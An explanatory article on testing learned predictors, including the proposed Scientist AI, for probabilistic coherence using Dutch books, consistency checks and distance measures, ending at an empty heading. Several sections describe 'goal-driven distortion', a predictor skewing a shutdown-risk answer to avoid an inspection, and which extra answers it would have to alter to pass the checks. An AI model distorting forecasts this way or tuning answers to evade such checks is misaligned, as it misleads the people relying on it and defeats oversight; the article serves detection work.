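# Testing a learned world model for probabilistic coherence across linked questions

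## Predictors, probabilities and coherence

A probabilistic predictor is a model, now usually a neural network, that takes a question and some context and returns the probability that the answer is yes. The standard way to test one is to collect a few thousand forecasts, wait for the outcomes, and check whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. This does not help with questions whose answers nobody will ever learn, or will learn only after harm has occurred, and many of the questions people would like to ask a very capable predictor are of this kind.

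A tester can test a predictor's coherence without knowing the correct answers. The tester asks several *linked questions*, whose answers constrain each other by logic or probability theory, and checks whether the replies are consistent. For example, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain has made a mistake whether or not it rains, because the two probabilities must sum to 100%.

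Some AI safety researchers propose building a powerful predictor with no aims of its own. They need evidence that a trained network fits that description, meaning that its answers are based on what the data support and are not biased towards bringing about some result. It is hard to say how much of that evidence coherence tests can supply, because the probabilities in a forecast can all be consistent with each other and still be wrong, even in a way that serves somebody.

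### The honest table

Take an industrial plant with one suspect component. Let C stand for "the component is defective" and H for "the plant shuts down within a year". A *world* is one complete way things could be, settling every proposition under discussion, so C and H between them make four worlds. A *joint distribution* assigns a probability to each world, and the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that correct reasoning from the inspection records and the failure rates of similar parts leads to this joint distribution:

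| | H (shutdown) | not-H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (defective) | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| not-C (sound) | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The totals, P(C) = 0.20 and P(H) = 0.20, are *marginal* probabilities. Dividing a cell by its row or column total gives a *conditional* probability. The chance of a shutdown is P(H | C) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60 given a defective component and P(H | not-C) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10 given a sound one. Averaging these two conditionals, weighted by the probability of each condition, gives the marginal P(H) = 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.20. This is the law of total probability.

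The four cells must sum to one, so three numbers determine the whole table. The four worlds combine into fourteen events that are neither impossible nor certain, and there are conditional questions as well. A full list of answers contains far more than three numbers, so the answers can be tested for coherence against one another.

The table gives the *honest posterior*, meaning the probabilities that follow from the prior (the probabilities before the data came in) and the data, regardless of what the answers will cause. An honest posterior is not necessarily true. The actual component is either defective or sound, and one more inspection could change the 0.20 a lot.

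### From the table to a network

Each additional yes-or-no proposition doubles the number of worlds. Three hundred propositions give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ worlds, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and exact Bayesian inference in its plainest form has to sum over all of them. The usual way to avoid this sum is *amortized inference*, in which engineers train a network to return the answer directly. This moves the computation for inference into training, which happens once and serves every later question.

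The network can be trained without a list of right answers. Working out P(C | H) directly may be hard, since it means adding up every way a shutdown can happen. The products P(C) × P(H | C) = 0.12 and P(not-C) × P(H | not-C) = 0.08 are much easier to get from a causal description of the plant. A training rule can penalise the network whenever its answers to "C given H" and "not-C given H" are not in the ratio 0.12 to 0.08, and the only probabilities in that ratio that sum to 1 are 0.60 and 0.40. The network is faster because it does without the table, but it computes each answer separately, and nothing in its construction forces two answers to come from the same joint distribution.

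The leading proposal for a predictor of this kind is the Scientist AI, which a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing at LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A preparatory stage rewrites the training text so that claims are attributed to their sources. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's overview for lay readers (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), uses Ptolemy as an example. It is false that the Sun goes round the Earth, but true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. A network trained on attributed statements like the second has to infer for itself whether the claims in them are true.

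LawZero plans to train the Predictor on those data. The Predictor takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the posterior probability Pₙ(y | x), where Pₙ is the prior conditioned on a fixed dataset of n examples. The training objective is never negative, and it reaches zero only when every answer equals the posterior. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which helps with testing because its answer to one linked question cannot depend on its answer to another.

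The Predictor can answer in two ways. It can return a probability directly, or a companion network, the Explainer, can first propose intermediate statements. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to those statements and to the answer given each of them, and averages. For H, the Explainer might propose C. The Predictor would then assign 0.20 to C, 0.60 to H given C and 0.10 to H given not-C, and the weighted average would again be 0.20. Bengio and colleagues describe the direct route as fast but potentially incoherent, and they intend the averaging partly to improve coherence.

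The Scaffold is ordinary code around the Predictor that determines what to release. One of its parts, the Guardrail, queries the Predictor for how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with releasing nothing, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a paper from outside the project, describes the same division between a Predictor without any signal about consequences and a Scaffold that chooses what to deploy. A tester who wants to learn about the Predictor should therefore query it directly, before the Scaffold has withheld or selected anything.

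None of this exists yet as a finished system. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for rewriting the training text but give no algorithm, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way. For now, testers can practise on ordinary language models.

### Steering through answers

People act on forecasts, so a predictor can influence the world even if it can only return a number. Suppose the plant's owner pays for an inspection whenever the stated probability of H exceeds 0.15. The honest answer of 0.20 would trigger an inspection, but 0.10 would not.

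Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed when it breaks a symmetry between outcomes by preferring one to another, all else being equal. In their example, a classifier that simply fits its observations has no goal in this sense, but one that gives double weight to a particular class has a preference. The central term of this subject, *goal-driven distortion*, extends the idea to predictors. It means a departure from the honest posterior whose pattern favours some outcome in the world.

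The definition is about patterns and doesn't depend on whether a network can want anything. One low number therefore proves very little, since any approximate predictor might return 0.10 where 0.20 is right. A tester would have grounds for suspicion if answers about shutdowns were too low whenever an inspection depended on them but correct when nothing did.

The Scientist AI design tries to prevent such patterns through consequence-invariant training, which never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that this alone is not a guarantee, because the randomness of training might still produce a dangerous Predictor, or something that pursues a goal might form inside the network. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. Under their assumptions, the probability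 that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share.

They argue that both factors are small. They also say that neither can be computed directly in practice, that searching for dangerous Predictors could refute a claim that R is small but could not certify it, and that the formal version of consequence-invariance is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior". The argument is therefore about what training is likely to produce, and anyone deploying a particular trained network still needs evidence about that network. This evidence is especially important because the Guardrail relies on the same Predictor it guards, so if the Predictor underestimates harm, the Guardrail will too. Coherence tests are appealing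 here because they require only the ability to ask the network questions.

### Coherence and de Finetti's theorem

A set of answers is *coherent* if at least one joint distribution could have produced all of them. Suppose a predictor returns P(C) = 0.20, P(H | C) = 0.60, P(H | not-C) = 0.10 and P(H) = 0.10. The first three answers determine the joint distribution of C and H, which gives P(H) = 0.20. The predictor's answer for P(H) is 0.10, so the set is incoherent. The other three answers are coherent on their own, so a test that never asked for P(H) would have missed the problem.

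In the 1930s, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti tied this definition to betting by treating each answer as a price. If the answer for H is 0.10, anyone may buy or sell, in any quantity, a ticket that costs 0.10 and pays 1 if H happens. If the answer for H given C is 0.60, the ticket costs 0.60, pays 1 if both happen, and refunds the 0.60 if C turns out false. De Finetti's theorem states that a set of answers is coherent exactly when no set of bets at these prices guarantees a profit.

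The four incoherent answers show how the winning bets work. A bettor buys one ticket on H, sells one ticket on "H if C" and one on "H if not-C", and sells half a ticket on C. The cells give the profit on each in every possible world:

| World | Buy H at 0.10 | Sell "H if C" at 0.60 | Sell "H if not-C" at 0.10 | Sell half of C at 0.20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, H | +0.90 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
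| C, not-H | −0.10 | +0.60 | 0 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| not-C, H | +0.90 | 0 | −0.90 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| not-C, not-H | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The bettor gains 0.10 without knowing anything about the plant.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If some joint distribution reproduces every price, then each ticket has an average profit of zero under that distribution. Any combination of tickets also has an average profit of zero, so it cannot make a profit in every world.

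The other half uses geometry. Each row of such a table, without the total, is a point in space with one coordinate per ticket. The weighted averages of these points form a solid region with the worlds at its corners. A joint distribution that reproduces all the prices is a set of weights that makes the average zero. (With H priced at 0.20, the weights 0.12, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.72 do this.) If no such weights exist, zero lies outside the region, and a plane can separate the two. A vector perpendicular to that plane, pointing toward the region, gives the stakes on each ticket, and those stakes make a profit in every world.

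This is useful even if nobody places a bet. For any finite list of answers, a computer can search for a joint distribution that fits them or for stakes that win whatever happens, and the theorem guarantees that exactly one of the two exists. The search doesn't require knowing the truth about C or H.

### Coherent and wrong

A predictor can be coherent without being accurate. One that put 0.25 in every cell of the plant's table would answer 0.50 to C, 0.50 to H and 0.50 to H given C. No bettor could be sure of beating it, although one who knew the honest table would win money on average. The same is true of a predictor whose table shifted probability away from all the shutdown worlds together. This case matters much more, because the predictor would be coherent despite being biased towards one outcome.

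Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured the two properties separately. He gave seven current language models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty pump, and asked in separate calls for the probability of an event, of each hidden cause, and of the event given each cause. The law of total probability links these answers. For every question he could also compute the correct probability from the numbers used to generate the records. He expressed gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p); near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

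The direct answers of the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, differed from their own decompositions by an average of 0.08 and 0.12, but from the correct probabilities by 0.34 and 0.38. Some of that error may come from questions that described the evidence only in words, where a model has to guess what number "usually" stands for. Even when the direct answer and the decomposition agreed to within 0.1, the seven models' direct answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average.

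Inferring error from incoherence is safer than inferring accuracy from coherence. If the direct answer and the decomposition disagree by some amount, at least one of them must be wrong by at least half that amount. The disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong, or whether the error has any cause besides approximation.

There will always be some approximation error, and Bengio and colleagues write that the Predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution". If a network with no goals returned P(C) = 0.21 and got everything else in the example right, the law of total probability would give P(H) = 0.205, but its stated answer would be 0.20. These answers would be incoherent by de Finetti's standard, and a bettor could make a guaranteed half a cent on a one-dollar ticket.

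## Testing negations, conjunctions, marginals and Bayes' rule

When nobody knows a program's correct output, programmers can still test it by running it on related inputs and checking that the outputs are consistent with each other, a method called metamorphic testing. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this idea to models that may know more than the people testing them. For example, to be consistent, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

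Researchers found consistency violations even in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any human. Its estimate of a player's winning chances changed by up to 69% when they rotated or mirrored certain boards in ways that make no difference to the game. Failures of that size were rare. On a scale from −1 to 1, these transformations moved the engine's evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 positions. Language models did worse on simpler rules. GPT-4 forecast sporting records that did not improve steadily from year to year, and GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more willing to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

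Fluri and colleagues also suggested that such tests might detect dishonest answers, assuming that a model can be consistent more easily when it answers truthfully. Dishonesty is easiest to detect when a model changes one answer but not the related ones.

### The procedure

For the plant, a test has five steps.

1. Write the propositions. Each one needs a definition and a date that settle every case. If H is "the plant shuts down within a year", the tester has to decide whether a two-day stoppage counts, and the question about not-H has to follow the same decision.
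2. Derive the constraints. A proposition's probability is the sum of the cells in which it is true, so any relation between those sums is a constraint on the answers.
3. Ask each question in a separate session, with the same inspection records as context every time.
4. Collect the numbers, and make sure that each recorded number is the one the predictor gave.
5. Compute the gaps. For an equation, the gap is the difference between the two sides. For an inequality, it is the distance by which an answer falls outside its bounds, or zero if it falls inside.

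The gaps in this section are plain differences in probability, although there are better scales for comparing one kind of violation with another.

### The identities

These constraints cover most of what a tester needs for two propositions. The numbers come from the plant's honest table.

- Negation: P(H) + P(not-H) = 1. Here 0.20 + 0.80 = 1.
- Conjunction bounds: max(0, P(C) + P(H) − 1) ≤ P(C and H) ≤ min(P(C), P(H)). A conjunction can't be likelier than either of its parts. The lower bound matters only when both parts are likely: two events with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6 must overlap by at least 0.3. Here 0 ≤ 0.12 ≤ 0.20.
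- Disjunction bounds: max(P(C), P(H)) ≤ P(C or H) ≤ min(1, P(C) + P(H)). Here 0.20 ≤ 0.28 ≤ 0.40.
- Consequence: if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). "C and H" implies H, and 0.12 ≤ 0.20.
- Marginal as a sum of joint cells: P(H) = P(C and H) + P(not-C and H). Here 0.20 = 0.12 + 0.08.
- Chain rule: P(C and H) = P(C) × P(H | C). Here 0.12 = 0.20 × 0.60.
- Bayes' rule: P(C | H) = P(C) × P(H | C) / P(H). Here 0.60 = 0.20 × 0.60 / 0.20. The rule follows from writing the same cell with the chain rule in both orders, as P(C) × P(H | C) and as P(H) × P(C | H).
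- Expected evidence: P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C) + P(not-C) × P(H | not-C). This is the law of total probability again. The name comes from treating C as evidence about H. Someone who is about to learn whether the component is defective should expect, on average, to end up with the probability of a shutdown they hold now.

Inequalities are weaker tests than equations. When P(C) and P(H) are both 0.20, any answer for "C and H" from 0 to 0.20 satisfies the conjunction bounds, so a predictor could return 0.02 instead of 0.12 and pass. If its answer for P(H | C) is 0.60, only 0.12 satisfies the chain rule. But this test uses three answers, and an ordinary error in any of them makes the two sides unequal.

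A set of answers can also satisfy every constraint on two propositions and still be incoherent as a whole. Suppose a predictor assigns a 50% chance to each of three pump faults (a worn bearing, a cracked impeller and a clogged intake) and no chance to any two occurring together. The answers about any two faults are coherent, since two exclusive events can each have a 50% chance, but all three together would need a total probability of 150%. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives exact conditions for answers about one pair of statements to fit a single joint distribution. These conditions have the same limitation, because meeting them for every pair does not establish one distribution for all the statements. A tester should therefore also search for one joint distribution that fits the whole list, as de Finetti's theorem permits.

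### Ten checks and a supply of questions

Nobody can write thousands of linked questions by hand. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a pipeline that generates them, together with ten checks. Six of the checks are identities from the list above: Negation, Consequence, And (the conjunction bounds), Or (the disjunction bounds), Cond (the chain rule) and ExpEvidence (expected evidence). They add four more:

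- Paraphrase: two wordings of the same proposition get the same probability.
- AndOr: P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).
- But: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not-A).
- CondCond: P(A) × P(B | A) × P(D | A and B) = P(A and B and D), which is the chain rule for three propositions.

The pipeline starts with single questions. Of those taken from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, 242 passed a quality filter. A language model wrote another 2,621 from news articles about events whose outcomes were already known. For a test about the distant future, GPT-4o wrote questions that would resolve by 2028, so that nobody could score the forecasts within a few months.

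GPT-4o then combined single questions into linked sets. One ExpEvidence set asks whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, whether the Democrats will win the US House in the 2026 midterms, and then the revenue question again under each election result. Many combinations would be absurd, such as asking for SpaceX's value if Sri Lanka's rice production rises, so a language model scored 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and Paleka and colleagues kept the best 200 for each check.

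Another call to a language model rejected question sets whose logic was wrong. One example in its instructions is that "At least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" seems to imply "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents by 2050", but does so only if the world's population is large enough. A coherent predictor could therefore give the second claim a lower probability than the first, and the tester would record a violation when the mistake was in the question. According to the paper, it is hard to write detailed criteria for a compound question that match its parts exactly, and only the newest language models of the time could do it.

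Most of their forecasters answered 5,000 sets of questions, 500 for each check. Testing one particular answer, such as the probability of H, requires sets that all include that question. They also sketch a version of the pipeline that builds such sets by generating related questions around a single source question.

The paper has no separate check for Bayes' rule, on the grounds that Cond, CondCond and ExpEvidence already cover conditional probabilities. They cover it only if the tester runs them in both directions. Cond starting from C compares P(C) × P(H | C) with the joint probability P(C and H), but does not test P(C | H). To test what the predictor infers about the component from a shutdown, the tester also has to start from H or use Bayes' rule directly.

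### Asking the questions

The most important choice is whether the predictor sees its earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three language models on linked forecasting questions, with each question in its own chat or with linked questions in one dialogue. The 30 scenarios covered probabilities that must sum to 1, events that contain other events, and pairs of wordings for the same event. In separate chats, the answers were open to a guaranteed betting loss in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In one dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one.

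Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a common representation that persists across conversations. A single dialogue is therefore the wrong setting for detecting distortion. A predictor that had already returned 0.10 for H could use that number to return 0.02 and 0.08 for the two joint cells. The answers would add up, but this would show only that the predictor can do arithmetic. Separate sessions prevent the predictor from using its earlier answers.

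The tester also has to choose between asking a language model to state a probability and reading the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. Stated numbers tend to be round. A predictor that rounded everything to the nearest 0.05 would return 0.10 for "C and H" and 0.20 and 0.60 for the other two terms of the chain rule, which leaves a gap of 0.02 from rounding alone. Word probabilities are finer, but some of the probability may go to other words, and not every company that sells access to a model reveals word probabilities. Their meaning also changes if the model reasons before it answers, because after a page of reasoning that concludes "yes", the next word may be almost certain even if the event isn't.

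The Scientist AI's Predictor would avoid this problem because it is designed to return a probability. But if it computes the probability of H by averaging over C, the expected-evidence identity for H and C holds by construction. Checking the identity is informative only if the Predictor estimates H directly.

Language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so testers may ask several times and average. Averaging reduces noise but can create incoherence. Suppose a predictor's answers in each session fit one of two coherent views of the plant. In one view, P(C) = 0.10 and P(H | C) = 0.80, so "C and H" has probability 0.08. In the other, P(C) = 0.30 and P(H | C) = 0.40, which gives 0.12. The averages are 0.20 for C, 0.60 for H given C and 0.10 for "C and H", but the product rule requires 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 for "C and H". Checks that use only unconditional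 answers, such as the sum of joint cells, don't have this problem, because the average of joint distributions is also a joint distribution.

Conditional questions need careful wording. Potash used "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check, the following", and then stated the condition. This makes clear that the condition is new information to be added to the records. In one of his items, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year, and the hidden cause is whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The model gets five separate questions, and the correct answers are 0.258 that the newspaper is careful, 0.742 that it is careless, 0.114 for closure if it is careful, 0.374 for closure if it is careless, and 0.307 for closure overall, which is the weighted average of the two conditionals.

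Some apparent incoherence comes from extracting the wrong probability from a reply. If a reply mentions a 20% defect rate for such components and then gives 0.12 for "C and H", a program may wrongly record 0.20. Potash improved his program after the first run, and the change altered 125 of the 1,890 answers from Claude Haiku 5.5, all of which he checked by hand. Some of the replies had given the answer first and then an explanation containing other numbers. He also re-asked every question whose reply had hit the length limit.

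Paleka and colleagues used a second model to extract the number from the first model's reasoned reply, because they were concerned that requiring a strict format would harm its reasoning. Their prompt tells the model to give a small probability if it thinks a NO is unlikely, which is presumably the reverse of what they meant. The models may well have ignored this instruction, but it could push some answers the wrong way, and those errors could look like a fault in the predictor.

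### A distortion of one answer

Now suppose the predictor returns 0.10 for H instead of the honest 0.20, which is enough to stop the plant's owner from paying for an inspection, while all its other answers about C and H stay honest. This is a *spot distortion*, which changes one answer and leaves the linked answers unchanged.

For the joint cells, the predictor still returns 0.12 for "C and H" and 0.08 for "not-C and H", which add up to 0.20, not the 0.10 it returns for H. The conjunction check also fails, because "C and H" is now more likely than H. Bayes' rule gives an impossible probability of a defective component given a shutdown, 0.20 × 0.60 / 0.10 = 1.20.

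The obvious fix is to answer 0.90 for not-H. The table shows the ten checks after that change, starting from H where the order matters. The CondCond check also uses a third proposition, that the plant loses its main customer, which has a probability of 0.50 given C and H.

| Check | Arithmetic with H at 0.10 and not-H at 0.90 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.10 + 0.90 = 1 | passes |
| Paraphrase | 0.10 = 0.10 | passes if every wording of H gets 0.10 |
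| Consequence | "C and H" at 0.12 should not exceed H at 0.10 | fails by 0.02 |
| And | 0.12 should not exceed the smaller of 0.20 and 0.10 | fails by 0.02 |
| Or | 0.20 ≤ 0.28 ≤ 0.30 | passes |
| AndOr | 0.10 + 0.20 against 0.28 + 0.12 | fails by 0.10 |
| But | 0.28 against 0.10 + 0.08 | fails by 0.10 |
| Cond | 0.10 × 0.60 against 0.12 | fails by 0.06 |
| CondCond | 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50 against 0.06 | fails by 0.03 |
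| ExpEvidence | 0.10 against 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 | fails by 0.10 |

Seven of the ten checks fail. The order matters. When Cond starts from C, it compares 0.20 × 0.60 with 0.12 and passes, because it doesn't use P(H).

All the answers except those for H and not-H fit one joint distribution, which gives H a probability of 0.20. This suggests that the model's answer of 0.10 for H is wrong, but does not prove it, because 0.10 could be right and several other answers wrong in a way that happens to agree. The failures also do not show why the model gave the wrong answers.

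Changing other answers makes different checks fail. Each row of the next table changes one honest answer, except that the first row also moves not-H to 0.90. Each cell gives the gap, or a dash if the check passes. Here the chain rule starts from C, Bayes' rule gives the probability of C given H, and expected evidence gives the probability of H.

| Change | Negation | Conjunction bounds | Sum of cells | Chain rule | Bayes' rule | Expected evidence |
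|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H from 0.20 to 0.10 | – | 0.02 | 0.10 | – | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Only not-H from 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.10 | – | – | – | – | – |
| "C and H" from 0.12 to 0.02 | – | – | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | – |
| H given C from 0.60 to 0.10 | – | – | – | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| H given not-C from 0.10 to 0.05 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.04 |
| C given H from 0.60 to 0.30 | – | – | – | – | 0.30 | – |

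A check can detect a change only if it uses the changed answer. The sum of cells uses no conditional answers, so it misses any change to them. Bayes' rule likewise misses changes to the joint cells. If a tester ran only these two checks, a predictor could understate the risk of a shutdown given a sound component and pass both.

### Why negation is the weakest check

A predictor that gives H any probability p passes the negation check if it gives not-H a probability of 1 − p, so the check alone does not limit its answer for H. A network might easily learn this rule, since it requires no knowledge of plants or components. If the tester rescales the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to sum to 1, those two numbers will always pass, so the tester has to ask about not-H as a separate question.

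Paleka and colleagues observe that a forecaster could pass the Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence checks by answering 50% to everything. It would also pass Consequence, And, Or and AndOr, and would fail only the But, Cond and CondCond checks. Under Cond, for instance, the probability of the conjunction should be 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, but the forecaster answers 0.50.

Results from real models also suggest that negation reveals little. For all seven models in Potash's experiment, the probabilities given to the possible hidden causes summed to 1 within a median of 0.02, even though several models had persistent gaps on the law of total probability. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's violations with its inaccuracy, measured by the Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome). On questions from forecasting websites, violations of Cond had a correlation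 of 0.92 with inaccuracy, against 0.60 for Negation. On questions from news articles, the correlation was 0.71 for Cond and −0.36 for Negation, so forecasters that broke the negation rule more tended to be slightly more accurate. They tested only a small selection of models from 2024, and part of the correlation arises because better models do better at everything. The comparison also covers only general accuracy, so it doesn't show how well either check detects a deliberate-looking change.

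A distorted predictor therefore has to change more answers to pass the other checks. Once H is at 0.10, moving not-H to 0.90 satisfies negation. To pass the sum-of-cells check, the predictor would also have to lower a joint answer, for example "C and H" from 0.12 to 0.02. The chain rule would then fail unless H given C also fell from 0.60 to 0.10.

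## Measuring how far a set of answers is from coherent

The spot distortion lowers P(H) from 0.20 to 0.10 and raises P(not-H) to match. Seven of the ten checks then fail, with gaps that add up to 0.43, and Bayes' rule has a gap of 0.60, though the actual error is 0.10. Overlapping checks count the same mistake several times, and dividing by a small probability inflates it. To compare two predictors, or one predictor's answers on two topics, a tester needs one number for the whole list of answers.

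### The linear program

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee with a Dutch book, a set of bets that wins whatever happens. By de Finetti's theorem, this profit is zero exactly when the answers are coherent.

This example uses three of the predictor's answers. It treats the two worlds without a shutdown as one, because each of the three questions has the same answer in both. A 1 means the proposition is true in that world.

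| Question | Answer | C, H | not-C, H | not-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C and H | 0.12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| not-C and H | 0.08 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Write pᵢ for the answer to question i and Mᵢⱼ for the 0 or 1 in world j. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ for each question, positive to buy and negative to sell. The stake is what the ticket pays out, not what it costs, so in world j the bet earns bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). The arbitrage profit is

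max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Without the cap on stakes, the bettor could double every bet and double the profit, so there would be no maximum.

The tester can find the largest guaranteed profit with a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The tester adds an unknown t for the guaranteed profit, requires t to be no larger than the profit in any world, and writes each stake as an amount bought minus an amount sold, where no amount is negative and all the amounts sum to at most 1. Standard software then finds the largest t. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that the solving time grows only polynomially with the number of worlds and questions, although the number of worlds can itself grow very fast.

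In the example, the best bets are to buy a third of a unit of H and sell a third of a unit each of "C and H" and "not-C and H". If the component is defective and the plant shuts down, the bettor wins 0.300 on H, loses 0.293 on "C and H" and wins 0.027 on "not-C and H". The total gain is 0.033, the same as in the other two worlds. This is a third of the 0.10 gap because the bettor must split the stake across three answers.

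### Why the profit is also a distance

The arbitrage profit is also the smallest δ for which the tester could make the answers coherent by moving each by at most δ. Here, raising H to 0.133 and lowering the other two to 0.087 and 0.047 makes them add up, and each answer moves by 0.033.

The bettor's guaranteed profit can't be more than this distance. Suppose a coherent set of answers differs from the predictor's by at most δ on each question. If the tickets sold at those coherent prices, the bettor's average profit would be zero under the joint distribution behind them. The predictor's prices differ from the coherent ones by at most δ per unit staked, and the bettor stakes at most one unit, so the average profit at the predictor's prices is at most δ. The guaranteed profit is the profit in the worst world, which can't exceed the average.

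The profit also can't be less than the distance. Andrews and Sarkar prove this with the minimax theorem from game theory. They treat the problem as a game in which the bettor chooses stakes, an opponent chooses a joint distribution π over the worlds, and the bettor receives the average profit under π. An opponent who moves second can do no better than put all the probability on the bettor's worst world, so this game has the same value as the original problem. The average profit is linear in the stakes and in π, so by the theorem the value is the same whichever player moves first.

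So suppose the opponent goes first and chooses π. Each question then has a known gap between the probability under π and the predictor's answer, and the bettor does best by staking the whole unit on the question with the largest gap. The opponent therefore chooses the π that makes the largest gap as small as possible, and δ is that gap.

The honest posterior is itself coherent, so by this result an arbitrage profit of 0.033 proves that at least one answer is at least 0.033 away from the posterior. The real error can be larger, and in H it is three times as large. A predictor that rounds to the nearest 0.05 moves each answer by at most 0.025, so rounding alone can't produce a profit above 0.025.

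### Squared distance and the Brier score

A second measure is based on accuracy. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) uses the Brier score as a penalty, but adds up the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes instead of averaging them. The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 0.60 probability expects a penalty of 0.2400 for saying 0.60 and 0.2425 for saying 0.65. If the penalty were the absolute difference, saying 0.65 would reduce the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

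Predd and colleagues prove that for every incoherent set of answers, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every possible world, and that no coherent set can be improved on in this way. The theorem holds for any continuous proper scoring rule. For the Brier penalty, the coherent set nearest in ordinary straight-line distance lowers the penalty by at least the square of that distance in every world. The coherent sets form a convex region whose corners are the possible worlds. The line from the predictor's answers to the nearest point in the region makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from there to any other point in it. By a version of Pythagoras' theorem, the nearest point is therefore closer to every world than the original answers are.

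The nearest coherent set in the example is again 0.133, 0.087 and 0.047.

| World | Penalty for the predictor's answers | Penalty for the replacement | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, H | 1.5908 | 1.5875 | 0.0033 |
| not-C, H | 1.6708 | 1.6675 | 0.0033 |
| not-H | 0.0308 | 0.0275 | 0.0033 |

The improvement of 0.0033 is the squared distance, and its square root, 0.058, is the Euclidean distance.

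The same inequality applies to the honest posterior, since it is also in the region, so the replacement as a whole is guaranteed to be closer to the honest answers. Here the squared distance from them falls from 0.0100 to 0.0067. But the replacement makes two correct answers worse and leaves H too low, at 0.133. An owner who pays for an inspection only when H is above 0.15 would still not pay for one. The distance is therefore useful for measuring the problem, but the nearest coherent set is a poor substitute for the right answers.

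### Logarithmic and frequentist metrics

Suppose one predictor gives 0.50 to an event and 0.60 to its negation, and another gives 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.10, and both allow an arbitrage profit of 0.05. The second pair seems worse, because its answers imply both an 11% and a 1% chance that the event won't happen. Paleka and colleagues wanted a measure that would score the second pair as worse and would put violations of different checks in the same unit.

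The arbitrage metric replaces fixed prices with a market maker who raises a price as people buy. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if it happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The metric is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee across the questions in a check. It needs no cap on stakes, because the price moves against the trader. It is the logarithmic counterpart of the Brier improvement, since the trader's profit equals the new prices' logarithmic score minus the old prices' score.

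For an event given probability p and its negation given probability q, the metric is −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)). The metric is 0.010 for the first pair, 0.057 for the second, and 0.019 for the three answers about the plant.

The frequentist metric of Paleka and colleagues compares a gap with the random error expected from a forecaster who simulates the world n times for each question and reports how often the event happened. For an event with probability p, that error has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The metric divides the gap by the standard deviation this implies, leaving out n. For the plant, that is 0.10 / √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92), or about 0.19. With 400 simulations per question, the gap would be almost four standard deviations.

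The metric's weakness is that it assumes errors are independent. A forecaster who counted every event in the same 400 simulations would be perfectly coherent, so the gaps come entirely from simulating each question separately. A network's errors on H and on "C and H" probably have common causes, in which case the standard deviation is wrong. The metric also needs a separate formula for each check, so it doesn't give one number for an arbitrary list of answers.

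### Other ways to size the bets

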